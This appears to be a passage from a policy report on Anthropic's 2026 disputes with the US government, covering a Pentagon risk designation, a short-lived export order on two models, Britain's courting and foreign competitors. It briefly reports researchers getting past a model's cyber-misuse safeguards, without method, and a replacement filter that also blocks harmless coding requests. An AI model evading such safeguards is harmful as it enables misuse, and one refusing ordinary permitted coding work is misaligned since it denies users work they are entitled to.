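On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

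Administration officials have publicly contradicted each other about Anthropic. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

### Britain's offer

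Britain tried to take advantage of the dispute. In early April, *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defense clash, FT says* (The Manila Times, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that British officials had drawn up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock listing. The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had reportedly also written to Amodei.

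In mid-April, Anthropic announced new London office space for 800 people. It had just over 200 staff in the city, according to Shehadi's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi that the move might be a political signal to the Trump administration, and that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could have sped it up. But she thought the expansion would probably have happened within a few years regardless, because London offers researchers and a way into the European market.

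OpenAI's plans support her view. That same week it signalled plans to more than double its British workforce, although it had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. Days earlier it had pulled out of its planned data centre in north-east England, citing energy costs and uncertainty about copyright law. Both companies were expanding their British offices, but neither was moving its main training there.

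If Anthropic filled every new desk in London, its staff there would equal about 15 per cent of its present workforce. That would be a real shift, but it would not exempt the company from any American rule. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq when it went public in November.

### The June export order

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

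On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, says he gave no reason for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited rules meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence services.

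Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same weaknesses. It said nobody could release a new frontier model under this standard. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process set out in law.

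The letter was also legally novel. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress questioned the order in a letter to Lutnick, asking whether the Commerce Department had skipped a required consultation and whether it had tested other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown.

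The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let selected partners use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission covered more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing the department's evaluation of the present risk that the models could be diverted.

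Anthropic made concessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute. According to Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

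### Customers and foreign competitors

Foreign developers used the order to promote their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three releases. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and promised borderless access. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana marketed Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

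Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The marketing was clearly a response to the order, but training a competitive model takes time, so Z.ai, at least, must have been preparing its release before 12 June.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that Washington showed foreign governments and businesses that their access to American AI could end overnight, and that these customers will now look for alternatives. Semafor reported that European officials were already complaining about their dependence on Washington. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not discuss developers leaving the United States, but if they are right, customers will leave long before any developer does, because changing suppliers is much easier than moving a laboratory.

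Their best figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models. Chinese models that anyone can download made up under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. But most of this growth came before the June order, and OpenRouter's users are the customers most willing to switch. Large companies often buy directly from AI developers under contract.

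Anthropic's revenue doesn't show a loss of customers either, as it rose by about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. But some foreign customers may have left while others spent more, and a government that decides to build its own model will need years to do so. The order's effect on foreign demand could therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also dispute the claim that compulsory review ruins an AI industry. China requires a security assessment before any model is offered to the public, and developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. These filings are stronger evidence about how fast companies can work under review than about whether they would leave, because Beijing also limits departures.

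### What Anthropic would have gained by leaving

Leaving the United States would have done little to solve either of Anthropic's problems. The Pentagon would have been no more willing to buy from a foreign company, and the law the appeals court applied covers "any person". The June order covered foreign staff wherever they were, so a laboratory in London would also have lost access to the models. The Commerce Department might have found it harder to control a model trained entirely in Britain, but Anthropic would have had to move its training there years earlier.

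Neither measure seems to have cost Anthropic enough to justify a move. The June order was in force for 18 days, and the company's other models stayed on sale. Even if all sales had stopped, Anthropic would have lost about $2.3 billion, based on its second-quarter revenue of about $127 million a day. Moving would have cost far more, and the company could not have finished before the controls ended. Nine months after the designation, the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from defence contracts. But government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, though some contractors may also have stopped using Claude. Suing was also much cheaper than leaving, and within weeks Anthropic won a temporary block on one of the two designations.

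Anthropic could have prepared for another order, since Lutnick kept the right to impose one. If it expected an 18-day shutdown of its best models every year, and those models earned a third of its revenue, it would expect to lose about $1.1 billion a year at its third-quarter revenue rate. That is in the range of the earlier estimates for a moderate security mandate, and moving abroad would not avoid most of the loss.

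Anthropic may have stayed because it is firmly tied to the United States, or because it had nothing to gain from leaving. Only a lasting rule that the company could escape by moving would help to tell these explanations apart.

The June order is even weaker evidence of what researchers would do, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's two newest models for only two weeks, less time than most people need to find another job.
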